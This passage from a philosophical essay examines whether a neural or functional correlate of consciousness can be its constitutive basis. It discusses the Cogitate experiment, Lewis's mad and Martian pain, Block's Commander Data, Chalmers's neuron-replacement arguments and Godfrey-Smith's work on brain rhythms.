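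But people may have noticed each switch and taken it for another change in the dots' direction. The study compared switches with these other changes, so any noticing that accompanied both would have cancelled out, like E in the table.

### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports work by the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers. They all agreed in advance which results would count against which theory, and only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

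Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. In each block of trials, they had to spot two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task but still clearly visible.

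Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what people saw. It also predicted a burst of activity there when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the contents of the workspace change at both moments. Integrated Information Theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the experience, and that visual areas would stay synchronised.

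| Test | Prefrontal cortex (workspace theory) | Back of the brain (Integrated Information Theory) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the picture | Faces could be told from objects, but there was little or no sign of which way a face was turned | Both were clear |
| Activity over time | A response when the picture appeared, but not the predicted one when it vanished | Some activity lasted as long as the picture, but information about orientation did not |
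| Connections between areas | Absent on the planned measure, brief on an exploratory one | The predicted sustained synchronisation was missing |

In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. Weak signals are an unlikely explanation, because many of the same electrodes responded when the pictures appeared, and ten electrodes in visual areas showed the predicted pattern. The evidence for the lasting activity predicted by Integrated Information Theory came from only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, argues that the more important lesson is how limited the measurements are.

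For Miller's problem, the failed predictions are more useful than the successful ones. People could see which way a face was turned. If the prefrontal cortex didn't represent this, it can't have been broadcasting it, and whatever constitutes that part of the experience must be elsewhere. Kozuch and Kriegel's argument from mismatches uses the same kind of reasoning. The inference depends on the measurements having missed nothing, but they could not pick out single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned companion test in monkeys and mice.

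We can conclude much less from the successes. Researchers could read a face's orientation very accurately from activity at the back of the brain, but that activity might have been part of the experience or part of the visual analysis that led up to it. Participants saw every picture clearly, so there were no unseen pictures for comparison. Ferrante and colleagues say they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to discover the correlates of consciousness. Also, a computer's ability to extract information from a brain area doesn't show that the brain uses that information. Partly for this reason, the test of where information could be found was not critical for Integrated Information Theory.

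A functionalist has a further reason for caution, because Ferrante and colleagues tested where each theory places its mechanism in the brain. They acknowledge that a theorist could change the location and keep the theory's computational core. The results therefore challenge the proposed realiser of a functional role much more than the theory's account of the role. Someone who thinks consciousness is global availability could accept all these results and look for the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex.

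### The same problem in functional terms

Describing the blocks by what they do, rather than as brain activities, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that G directs attention to the face, that A, B and C make information about the face available to other processes, that M stores this information in memory, and that a sixth block reports it. These are all functional descriptions at about the same level of detail, and all these processes may accompany every experience of a face that researchers study. According to functionalism, the experience consists in some role, but this leaves open whether attention, memory and report belong to that role or merely come before or after it.

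The guest list has the same feature. Suppose the program on this laptop always reads the names from a file, sorts them and prints the result. All three steps appear at the level of the algorithm, so choosing the right level doesn't show that printing is not part of sorting.

How far the role extends is a separate question from the choice of grain, which is about how much detail a description should keep. Someone who defends the collapse claim by describing a correlate "at the right level" has to answer both questions, because a description at the right level can still include too many processes or too few.

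Attention is the most disputed case. Naber, Frässle and Einhäuser (2011), in *Perceptual Rivalry*, point out that people who attend to one of two rival images see it for longer, and that distraction slows the switching. We would expect both effects if attention were part of the experience, but also if it were only a cause of it. Some researchers nearly equate attention with consciousness, while others think that experiments have already separated the two.

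Memory raises a similar difficulty. Ferrante and colleagues ran a separate experiment, which included a surprise memory test, to confirm that people had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures. People who remember a picture have probably seen it, so the test is a sensible check, but it can't show whether storing the picture was part of seeing it or happened afterwards.

### Don't causes and effects define the role?

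A better functionalist reply is that Miller's colours don't suit functional states. Pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing. If these causes and effects are what make it pain, there seems to be no line between what constitutes the state and what causes it or results from it.

This is partly right, but it conflates what makes a state count as an experience with what the experience is made of. Somebody is a parent only because they have a child, yet the child is not part of the parent. Similarly, a state may count as pain only because it tends to cause wincing, without the wincing being part of the pain. Miller's distinction between parts, causes and effects therefore still applies to the realiser, the state that plays the functional role. But he doesn't consider that a downstream process can matter to whether a state is an experience at all, because an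 experience may have to be the kind of state that tends to produce that process.

The people who only watched in the experiment by Frässle and colleagues didn't report what they saw, but they could have if asked. A functionalist who thinks that this ability is part of what makes a state conscious can therefore accept that the activity of reporting, and the P3b with it, comes after the conscious state.

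So the functionalist can stop asking which activities are red blocks and ask instead which tendencies belong to the role. That is a better question, but it still requires a distinction between correlate and constitutive basis, because some tendencies that accompany an experience may help to make it an experience while others may be incidental. Dennett, who identifies consciousness with influence over the rest of the brain, would include the tendency to affect memory and speech. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme associates experience with visual processing in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones, whether or not the person is attending. A functionalist could turn his proposal into a narrower role, which an experience could play without affecting memory or speech.

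The disagreement shows up in a classic experiment in which people briefly saw a grid of nine items. If a signal just afterwards indicated which item to report, they nearly always could, but when they tried to report as many as possible, they averaged about four. Block thinks they experienced more than they could take in. On the narrow role, they may have experienced all nine in detail, but on the wider role, whether they did depends on what "available" means. Each item was available in that the person could have reported it if asked in time, but only about four were available together.

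Isolated stimulation, in which an experimenter switches off attention, memory and report and then activates A and B to see whether the face appears, would not easily settle this. If an experience has to be able to affect memory and report, switching those processes off would abolish the experience even though A and B were active. On the narrow role, the person would still see the face but couldn't say so. If the experimenter turned the reporting process back on to ask them, she would also restore one of the tendencies whose importance she was trying to test.

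## Martian pain and the kind of functionalism that is granted

Two functionalists can agree on which tendencies make up the role of pain and still disagree about what pain is. One may think that being in pain is having some state or other that plays the role, while the other thinks that pain is the particular state that plays it. The philosopher David Lewis showed this in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), an essay about two invented characters.

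### The madman and the Martian

The madman is a human being who feels pain just as we do, but his pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. The Martian's pain has all the usual causes and effects, but he has no C-fibres. His mind is hydraulic, and pinching him inflates small cavities in his feet.

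Lewis wanted a theory on which both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. As Alward explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (2004), plain functionalism leaves out the madman, because none of his states plays the role of pain. The plain identity theory, on which pain is whatever state plays that role in us, leaves out the Martian.

Lewis therefore combined the two. A state is pain *for a population* if it has the usual causes and effects of pain in nearly all of that population's members. An individual is in pain when he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. C-fibre firing is pain for humans, so the madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire, even though the firing doesn't have the usual causes and effects in him. For Martians, pain is the inflation of cavities in their feet.

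Lewis gives four criteria for the appropriate population: it is the human population, the individual belongs to it, the individual is unexceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward applies these to a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate with unusual causes and effects. Martians in general meet the second and fourth criteria, humans the first and fourth, and mad Martians the second and third. If all the criteria count equally, the three populations tie.

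Changing the weights seems to lead to a contradiction. Comparing the madman with other humans requires being human to count for more than being unexceptional, because he might belong to some wider biological group in which his arrangement is normal. But comparing a robot with other robots rather than with us requires the opposite ranking, because robots are not a natural kind. Alward concludes that the theory may be beyond saving.

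That conclusion is hasty, because the contradiction arises only if belonging to a population and the population's being a natural kind count about equally. Weights of 2, 5, 1 and 2 for the four criteria produce the intended answer in all these cases, but the only reason to choose those weights is that they produce these answers.

Schwitzgebel, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), objects that Lewis's theory makes pain depend on facts outside the creature. If only living people count towards the population, killing everyone whose C-fibres work in the usual way might relieve the madman's pain without anybody touching him. This seems to me a serious problem, because a scientist who knew everything about the madman's brain would still have to look at other people's brains to find out whether he was in pain.

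### Is pain the role or what plays it?

The clerk who sorted the guest list used a coin as a "not finished yet" marker. Someone could say that being such a marker is just playing that part in the sorting. Someone else could say that the marker on the clerk's desk is the coin, and that its part in the sorting is only how we identify it.

Role functionalists identify pain with what *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) describes as a second-order property, the property of having some first-order state that plays the right role. A human and a Martian can then share literally the same mental state. On this view, the constitutive basis of pain is functional, and C-fibre firing, the neural correlate, merely realises pain in humans.

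*Realiser functionalists* take the second view. They use the role to identify the state that is pain. In humans, the constitutive basis of pain is then the neural correlate itself. The Martian's pain is a different physical state, but he and we share what Lewis called the attribute of having pain.

Realiser functionalism can more easily explain how pain causes behaviour. Suppose someone stubs a toe and winces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if C-fibre firing and other physical events fully explain the wince, the higher-level property of having some state that plays the pain role seems to contribute nothing to causing it. This problem does not arise if pain *is* C-fibre firing, as realiser functionalism holds.

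In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis sets out the realiser view as an argument:

1. Pain is the state that plays the pain role. (This is what "pain" means.)
2. C-fibre firing is the state that plays the pain role. (This is for science to discover.)
3. Therefore pain is C-fibre firing.

Unlike the argument for the collapse claim, this one is valid. Its first premise specifies the role, and its second is that C-fibre firing plays that role, not just that it occurs whenever people are in pain. The conclusion is also contingent, since some other state could have played the role. Lewis was not sure that he was a functionalist, given how much people disagree about what the word means.

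At the end of the 1980 essay, which he reprinted with his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis argues that a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of what makes it feel painful, because "pain is a feeling." He therefore rejects the objection that his account is only about the word "pain" and leaves out how pain feels.

### Where the grain comes from

Functionalists also differ over where the description of the role comes from, and this affects the collapse claim more than the choice between role and realiser does.

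*Analytic functionalists*, Lewis among them, take the role from what everybody tacitly knows about minds. They collect the commonplaces about pain and replace the name of each mental state with a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's crude account of pain then becomes the sentence "There are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z*, *w* and wincing or moaning." Here *x* is pain, and the other three are the belief, desire and anxiety that go with it. Because the sentence contains no mental words, it can define all four states together without circularity. Philosophers call it a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.

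The collapse claim is strongest here. The meaning of "pain" determines how finely its functional role must be specified, so a role functionalist who finds a property that fits the definition has found what pain consists in. Chalmers asked for an account of this kind for consciousness, and analytic functionalists think ordinary speakers already have one for pain.

Defining pain by its everyday causes and effects makes the definition very coarse. Common sense links pain to injuries and groans, but it includes nothing about whether information has to compete for a place in a workspace. The noticeboard robot and the bottleneck robot would therefore have the same claim to be in pain, as long as their states had the everyday causes and effects. Critics worry that such a definition could even fit the economy of Bolivia, an example from Ned Block.

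Lewis also accepts that a state may deserve the name "pain" even if it plays the role imperfectly, and that our use of the word doesn't settle how well it must play it. So in some borderline cases there would be no fact about whether a state is pain, and no experiment could settle the question.

*Psychofunctionalists* take the role from the best scientific psychology. This lets them draw distinctions that common sense misses, such as that between depression and listlessness. It also makes the collapse claim hardest to defend, because a scientific account of the human mind contains far more than anyone would want to include in the definition of an experience.

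For example, in Dehaene and Naccache's model, activity has to circulate for about a tenth of a second. Suppose the Martian has a workspace too, but his plumbing takes two seconds. He has no conscious experiences of our kind if the role includes the timing, but he may if it includes only the circulation. A good psychology textbook would list both the circulation and its timing, without marking one as essential and the other as a peculiarity of humans.

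Some psychofunctionalists accept the stricter answer and say that only creatures psychologically like us share our mental states. Others will think it parochial to deny somebody pain because he is slow. A psychologist who studied both species would probably look for generalisations that covered both, and so would arrive at a coarser role than one who studied only humans. How coarse the role is would then depend partly on which species psychologists chose to study.

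*Machine functionalists* identify mental states with the states of a program. They describe the program with a table that gives, for each state and each input, the next state and the output. A table for the clerk would look like this:

| Coin shows | Next pair in order | Next pair out of order | End of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Leave the coin, move on | Turn it to heads, swap the cards | Stop |
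| Heads | Leave the coin, move on | Leave it, swap the cards | Turn it to tails, start again |

The table is completely definite, but its grain, like that of any program, depends on what someone has already decided to count as one step. This table treats checking whether two names are in order as a single step. A finer table would have separate states for comparing the first letters, then the second letters, and so on, and it would describe the same clerk equally well.

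Machine functionalism also makes it hard for two people to share a mental state, because each state in the table is a state of the whole system. Two people with the same headache would be in different states if only one of them were also thinking about lunch. Most functionalists have since moved to definitions like the Ramsey sentence, which can pick out a headache on its own.

Realiser functionalists cannot avoid these choices by saying that human pain is neural. They need a role to identify the neural state, and a wider role may pick out a different one. They then have to decide how much detail to include in that state, since even "C-fibre firing" leaves out the position of every ion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a realiser may itself count as a functional state relative to a lower level.

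### When the link is a law of nature

Lewis imagines an opponent who points out that people who have never tried Vegemite could not learn what it tastes like from any amount of functional or physical information. The opponent concludes that functionalists have missed a further kind of information. Lewis replies that tasters gain abilities, such as recognising the taste and predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He couldn't allow that they gain information, because there would then be possibilities that matched in every functional and physical respect but differed in experience, which he says "would be defeat".

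Chalmers thinks that such possibilities are coherent, but he still calls his own view *nonreductive functionalism*. It holds that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences, because a law of nature connects the organisation with the experience. (He argues for this by imagining that somebody's neurons are gradually replaced with chips.) If he is right, the correct functional correlate is a completely reliable guide to what Martians and machines experience, but their experiences don't consist in it.

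| View | C-fibre firing in humans | The functional property |
|---|---|---|
| Role functionalism | A correlate that realises pain | The constitutive basis of pain |
| Realiser functionalism | The constitutive basis of human pain | A way of picking out the state that is pain |
| Nonreductive functionalism | Part of what realises the organisation | A correlate that brings pain by a law of nature |

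The collapse claim is therefore false on nonreductive functionalism, even if researchers choose the level well. Anyone who uses the claim has to mean the ordinary, reductive kind of functionalism defined at the start.

### Could an experiment tell the links apart?

Kozuch and Kriegel offered identity, constitution and causation as explanations of a perfect match between neural and conscious properties. If the two properties are identical, the match is no more surprising than Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens always being in the same room. Constitution is weaker because it allows different neural properties to underlie the same experience, but once the neural facts are in place, the experience could not have been absent. If the relation is causal, as Chalmers holds, the same neural facts could have occurred without the experience had the laws of nature been different.

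Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, considers two experiments that might distinguish causation from constitution. One relies on timing. A cause normally comes before its effect, whereas water is present at the same time as the H₂O molecules that constitute it. But suppose one neural state regularly occurs just before an experience and another occurs at the same moment as the experience. A dualist can say that the earlier state causes the experience, a materialist can say that the later one constitutes it, and the recordings fit both views.

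Measuring more precisely would not help much. Researchers can time an experience only through introspection, so they would have to know how long introspection takes. They could trace a signal to the neural state that underlies the introspective judgment, but they would then need to know whether that state *is* the conscious judgment or causes it a moment later, which is the question they started with.

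The other test is to look for a mechanism. A series of chemical steps connects striking a match to its lighting, whereas no such series connects H₂O to water. Intermediate steps between a brain process and an experience would therefore suggest causation. But Chalmers's laws are supposed to be fundamental, so he expects no intermediate steps either. Kriegel does not claim to have proved that no experiment could work, and recalls that Wittgenstein supposedly thought it was nonsense that people would one day walk on the moon.

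If experiments can't decide between identity and causation, philosophers usually turn to simplicity. Identity is simpler because it requires only one property, while causation requires two. Biologists also have good reason to prefer simpler hypotheses. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which more likely originated once, in a common ancestor, than twice. Kriegel points out that this argument is about the number of *events*. Two independent events with chances of 70% and 50% have a 35% chance of both happening. Materialists and dualists disagree about how many *kinds* of thing exist, and no similar calculation shows that a world with fewer kinds is more probable.

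Unity looks like a more promising reason to prefer constitution to causation. Kozuch and Kriegel observe that, on the usual picture, every other high-level property is identical to something microphysical or constituted by it, so consciousness would be the only exception if it were merely caused by the physical. Kriegel doubts that this makes causation less likely to be true, since we have no independent way of knowing how unified the world is. I think it does make causation less likely. If life, heat and heredity all turned out to consist in something physical, that is evidence that consciousness does too, though not strong evidence if Chalmers is right that the comparison between consciousness and life fails.

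### The strength of the link and the choice of property

Kozuch and Kriegel's three hypotheses all concern the same neural properties and differ only in how tightly those properties are linked to consciousness. Broadcast, limited workspace and neuron-level organisation are different properties that might be linked to it. A functionalist can say that consciousness consists in one of them and still not know which.

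The two questions are independent. Here are four combinations of answers and what each implies about the bottleneck robot, which has a limited workspace but is not organised like a brain. The second row assumes a law that attaches consciousness only to the named property.

| | Limited workspace | Neuron-level organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness consists in the property | Conscious | Not conscious |
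| A law of nature attaches consciousness to the property | Conscious | Not conscious |

The verdict on the robot changes along a row but not down a column. A role functionalist and a nonreductive functionalist who both choose the limited workspace disagree about what could happen under other laws of nature, but they would agree about every actual robot. The two people in the top row reach different verdicts, even though both are functionalists in the ordinary sense.

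Ordinary functionalism settles the row, because on that view consciousness consists in playing a role or in whatever plays that role. It leaves the column open, except that the property, or the description that picks it out, must be functional. Disputes about particular animals and machines are nearly always about the column, so people can pursue them without first agreeing on the metaphysics.

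## Commander Data, neuron replacement and how fine the functional description must be

Philosophers usually use two imagined duplicates of a person to test whether consciousness depends on the brain's material. Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*, shares the everyday psychology that anyone living with us would notice, but his brain works on different principles. The other duplicate is made by replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, until no neurons remain. Functionalists already hold that consciousness doesn't depend on the material, but the two duplicates also match us at very different levels of detail. Functionalists still have to say whether matching our everyday psychology is enough for consciousness, or whether the match has to extend to the neurons or further.

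### Block's argument about Data

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) asks whether we could ever have good grounds for believing that Data was conscious, or that he wasn't. Block takes the example from an episode in which a court decides whether a scientist may dismantle the android without knowing how to reassemble him.

Block stipulates that Data shares all the causal relations that common sense recognises among our inputs, mental states and behaviour, and whatever follows from those, but no others. Data moans when something injures him, because everybody knows that pain makes people moan. He needn't obey laws that only psychologists know, such as the one relating the strength of a stimulus to the smallest change that people can notice. His brain is made of silicon chips, and the states in it that correspond to our conscious states share with our brain mechanisms only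 properties that a toaster also has.

The argument has four steps:

1. For all we know, something like Data is possible. We have no reason to think that every system with our everyday psychology must share some deep physical property.
2. Data's similarity to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it.
3. The physical difference between his brain and ours does not by itself justify believing that he isn't conscious.
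4. We have no idea what evidence would justify a belief either way.

To support the second step, Block imagines finding that a state that only regulates the pituitary gland in humans plays the role of pain in some duplicate. This would weaken the case that the duplicate felt something, though it wouldn't prove that it felt nothing. For the fourth step, Block admits that he has no argument he is happy with and hopes that readers who have come this far will find it obvious. His main consideration is that the science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar brains. To extend it to creatures like Data, we would need to include some of them in the evidence, and we can't do that without already knowing whether they are conscious.

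If Data is conscious and consciousness is physical, he must have something physical in common with us. Consciousness could be the property of having either our kind of brain mechanism or Data's, but Block doubts that anyone could have good reason to believe this. Water freezes by forming a lattice and molten glass hardens without one, and scientists treat these as different processes rather than defining freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening without one".

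Another possibility is *superficialism*, the view that consciousness is the everyday organisation that Data shares with us. Suppose psychologists found that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. Identifying pain with a disposition to say "ouch" might help to explain why people in pain say "ouch", but it wouldn't explain the change in pitch. Block sees no reason why the effects we know about from common sense should need a different explanation from the rest. He concludes that we can't see how anyone could come to know that superficialism is true, but he doesn't say that it is false.

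### The same problem for a functionalist

Analytic functionalists would reject the second step. They think Data is conscious because he fits the everyday definition of consciousness, and that nothing about his chips could change this. Block sets their view aside from the start, but he thinks his problem does apply to psychofunctionalism, which takes the functional role of consciousness from scientific psychology or neuroscience.

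Psychofunctionalists can't object to silicon as such, but they can suspect that Data's states don't fill the whole functional role. Block gives them grounds when he says that Data's states differ functionally from ours "in all sorts of fine-grained ways". The pituitary example is then much less persuasive. If a state does everything that pain does in us, it doesn't matter that a similar state controls a gland in humans, unless this is evidence that the state doesn't do everything pain does.

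Block argues that we can't find out whether Data is conscious by checking whether he obeys the laws of human consciousness. His example is a law that holds for all the human senses, on which the perceived strength of a stimulus grows as its physical strength raised to some power. Suppose the power for brightness is one half in humans, so that a light has to be four times as strong to look twice as bright, but one in Data, so that he judges the same light to be four times as bright. This difference might be evidence that he has no experience of brightness, or it might be a harmless peculiarity of his hardware. To know which, we would have to know whether the law governs consciousness itself or only the way human brains realise it, and we can't settle that without settling whether creatures like Data are conscious.

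The power law is a functional property because it relates inputs to internal states and judgements, so the example works equally well if we accept functionalism. Data doesn't fit a description of the role that includes the power law, but he may fit a less detailed one that omits it. The harder problem therefore remains, as a problem about how detailed the functional description must be. Block considers identifying consciousness with its *total* functional role, but rejects this because it would rule Data out without argument. That is fair, but a functionalist can choose any of the many levels of detail between everyday psychology and the total role.

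### Robot babies and best explanations

Brian McLaughlin responded to Block at a conference in 2001 and in print in 2003, arguing that we should conclude Data is not conscious. In Block's account of the conference response, McLaughlin argued that similar behaviour matters only as evidence of a similar physical make-up. Babies behave very differently from adults, and a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease may hardly behave at all, but we are confident that both have sensations because their brains are like ours. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it felt anything. Similarly, Data's behaviour should count for little once we learn what he is made of.

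Block answers that Data might still share a physical basis with us, either one of the "either our mechanism or his" kind or the one that superficialists propose. He says McLaughlin gives no reason to think otherwise. Block adds that behaviour can reveal quite a lot about internal structure. For example, researchers worked out the basic two-stage design of human colour vision from observations like the fact that no colour looks both red and green, before anyone had found the physiology.

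A functionalist has a better reply. A baby differs from an adult in everyday psychology, but its neurons affect one another in much the same way as an adult's do, and so do many of the paralysed patient's neurons. In McLaughlin's human examples, similar material always comes with similar fine-grained organisation, so they can't show that the material is what matters. The examples do suggest that consciousness doesn't require matching an adult's everyday psychology, but they don't show that it requires a neuron-level match, because the baby and the adult may also share some organisation at an intermediate grain.

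In a 2004 reply, Jakob Hohwy challenged the claim that we can't conceive of any evidence that would settle the matter, arguing that inference to the best explanation could provide it. Block himself thinks we accept that water is H₂O because the identity explains so much, such as why ice floats. We could reason about consciousness in the same way, and a good explanation of it in humans might help us identify it in other creatures. Suppose the limited workspace turned out to explain a great deal about human experience, and Data had one that explained the corresponding facts about him. We would then have at least the beginnings of a case that he was conscious.

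Hohwy is right that evidence of this kind is conceivable, so Block's fourth step is too strong. But an explanation can succeed at several levels of detail at once. If a limited workspace explains something about human experience, the neuron-level organisation that realises the workspace in us also explains it, in more detail. Anyone who wants to apply the workspace explanation to Data has to show that the extra detail adds nothing important.

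### Fading qualia

The neuron replacement argument uses a fine-grained functional description from the start. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues for *organisational invariance*, the principle that systems with the same organisation at a fine enough grain have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) This principle underlies his nonreductive functionalism. Specifying a system's organisation means listing its components, each component's possible states, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. By "fine enough", Chalmers means fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient, and that a coarser level might be.

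The fading qualia argument starts by assuming the opposite of what Chalmers wants to prove:

1. Suppose a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, has the same organisation as he does but no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could then turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. The organisation would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way his experience would have to disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
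4. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it disappeared gradually, there would be someone halfway, called Joe, whose experience had faded but not gone. At a basketball game, Joe would talk about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink and a murky brown.
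6. Joe would be rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. This is very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

People do sometimes make mistakes of this kind, such as some blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' ways of forming beliefs are impaired, whereas Joe forms beliefs as well as anyone. John Searle, a critic of functionalism, imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could be the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

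### Dancing qualia

The fading argument gives us reason to think that Robot has experiences, but not that they are like ours. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The dancing qualia argument is meant to exclude this:

1. Suppose Chalmers sees red when he looks at an apple and his silicon duplicate sees blue.
2. Line up the intermediate cases at every tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbours in the line must have noticeably different experiences.
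3. For simplicity, let the neighbours be Chalmers and a man called Bill, who sees blue and differs from him only in having one silicon circuit. Surgeons put a copy of that circuit into Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch between it and his own neurons.
4. Flipping the switch makes Chalmers just like Bill, so the apple changes from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance".
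5. His organisation stays the same, so he notices nothing, even while staring at the apple.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change. The duplicate therefore probably sees red as well.

Chalmers limits the replaced portion to about a tenth because replacing half the brain might create a new person, with no earlier experience to compare. He also admits that the argument doesn't exclude some differences, such as very slight ones in colour or ones that depend on the speed of the system.

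Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disputes the last step. If the back of the brain sends the front exactly the same signal before and after the switch, it doesn't seem absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Similarly, if someone replaces bubble sort with merge sort in a program that sorts and then prints the guest list, the printing step receives the same list as before, so it can't detect the replacement, even though the sorting has changed a good deal.

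This weakens Chalmers's claim about actually carrying out the experiment. He predicts that he would report a constant red, and thinks this would be hard to dispute as evidence. But if the circuits do the same job, he would report a constant red whether or not his experience changed, so the report isn't evidence for either view. That leaves only the general principle that attentive people notice large changes in their experience. The principle is reasonable, but we learned it from ordinary cases, where nobody had arranged for the rest of the brain to receive identical signals.

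### What replacement can and cannot show

Functionalists already think that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, but they still need these arguments because functionalism doesn't guarantee that this organisation is as coarse as a pattern of activity among neurons. It might include what happens inside each neuron, in which case a chip could do a neuron's job for its neighbours and still leave out something essential. If Chalmers's arguments work, they rule this out, at least under the actual laws of nature, and the silicon brain, with its artificial part for each neuron, would be conscious. Chalmers accepts that the same would be true of a large population whose members each did the job of one neuron.

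The arguments don't show that anything less than a neuron-level match is enough, so they leave open whether the noticeboard robot, the bottleneck robot or Data is conscious. Turning a person into Data would change the person's organisation, and Chalmers agrees that experience can fade when functioning changes, as it does when somebody falls asleep.

The method might seem to extend to coarser grains if we replace larger parts. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's entire visual system with a box that sent the rest of her brain the same signals but produced them in a completely different way. She would reason as before and still call the uniforms bright red. If her experience had faded, she would be as badly mistaken as Joe, so the internal workings of the visual system seem not to matter either.

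But the surgeons could keep using larger boxes, until a single box produced all her behaviour from an enormous list of prepared responses. Very few functionalists would say that this box must be conscious. The extended argument has to fail before that point, most plausibly when the boxes take over her reasoning, because Joe's predicament is implausible only if a rational person is still there to be mistaken. To say when she stops reasoning and only appears to reason, we would need to know how much internal detail reasoning requires. We therefore can't use this method to find the right grain for consciousness unless we already know the right grain for rational judgement.

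Chalmers also says that his arguments don't show that functional organisation is *constitutive* of experience. They support only nonreductive functionalism.

### A millisecond here or there

All these thought experiments assume that a chip can do the same thing as a neuron. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. If a chip responds a millisecond late, the brain works slightly differently. These small differences will accumulate as the surgeons replace more neurons, so there is no reason to assume that experience stays the same, and it could change "first a little, then a lot."

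When Godfrey-Smith presented this argument in a talk, Chalmers objected that brains are noisy. The same neuron in the same situation might respond slightly earlier or later, so a chip only has to respond within that range. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so small differences compound over time, and comparing single responses misses this.

Compounding alone doesn't threaten consciousness, though. If a woman drinks coffee, her brain will follow a different course from the one it would have followed without it, and the two courses may diverge more and more, but she is conscious either way. The divergence matters only if it affects something that experience depends on. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his argument only makes it possible to ask whether the biological details matter, and doesn't show that they do.

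Godfrey-Smith thinks they probably do, because nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons, but brains also have large-scale electrical rhythms, which spread more diffusely and depend partly on ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire. In humans these rhythms are associated with attention, sleep and anaesthesia. He suggests that they might explain why an experience feels like a single whole, with bodily feelings and mood affecting everything else, since many influences can alter one large pattern at once.

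Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In a 2020 experiment by Grabowska and colleagues, flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies normally prefer the large object, and their brain activity matched its flicker more closely. The researchers then activated a reward circuit to make the flies associate the small object with reward. The flies paid more attention to it, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with its flicker.

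The experiment links the rhythm to attention, but not yet to experience. It also raises Miller's problem again, because the rhythm could be part of attending, a cause of it or a by-product. Block has raised a further difficulty with Godfrey-Smith, which is that electric lights and other devices constantly expose us to flicker that might disturb these rhythms. If the rhythms mattered a great deal to experience, we would expect to have noticed the effect. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and doesn't answer it.

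If the rhythms do matter, functionalists have to ask what they do. Suppose a chip passes on a neuron's signals correctly but doesn't contribute to the brain's large-scale rhythm. If the rhythm affects other neurons, the chip hasn't reproduced everything the neuron did, so Chalmers's principle doesn't apply. If it affects nothing, functionalists have no reason to include it in the functional role. They can therefore accept Godfrey-Smith's evidence without treating living tissue as special in itself. Godfrey-Smith doesn't treat it that way either. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right network, a point of view and hardware with similar large-scale patterns, but that ordinary computers don't qualify, whatever program they run.

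### Jobs that only neurons can do

Godfrey-Smith credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with changing his mind. She objected to the usual claim that the brain's hardware is irrelevant. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. A button could have replaced the clerk's coin because the coin only had to stay put, but a neuron has to do far more.

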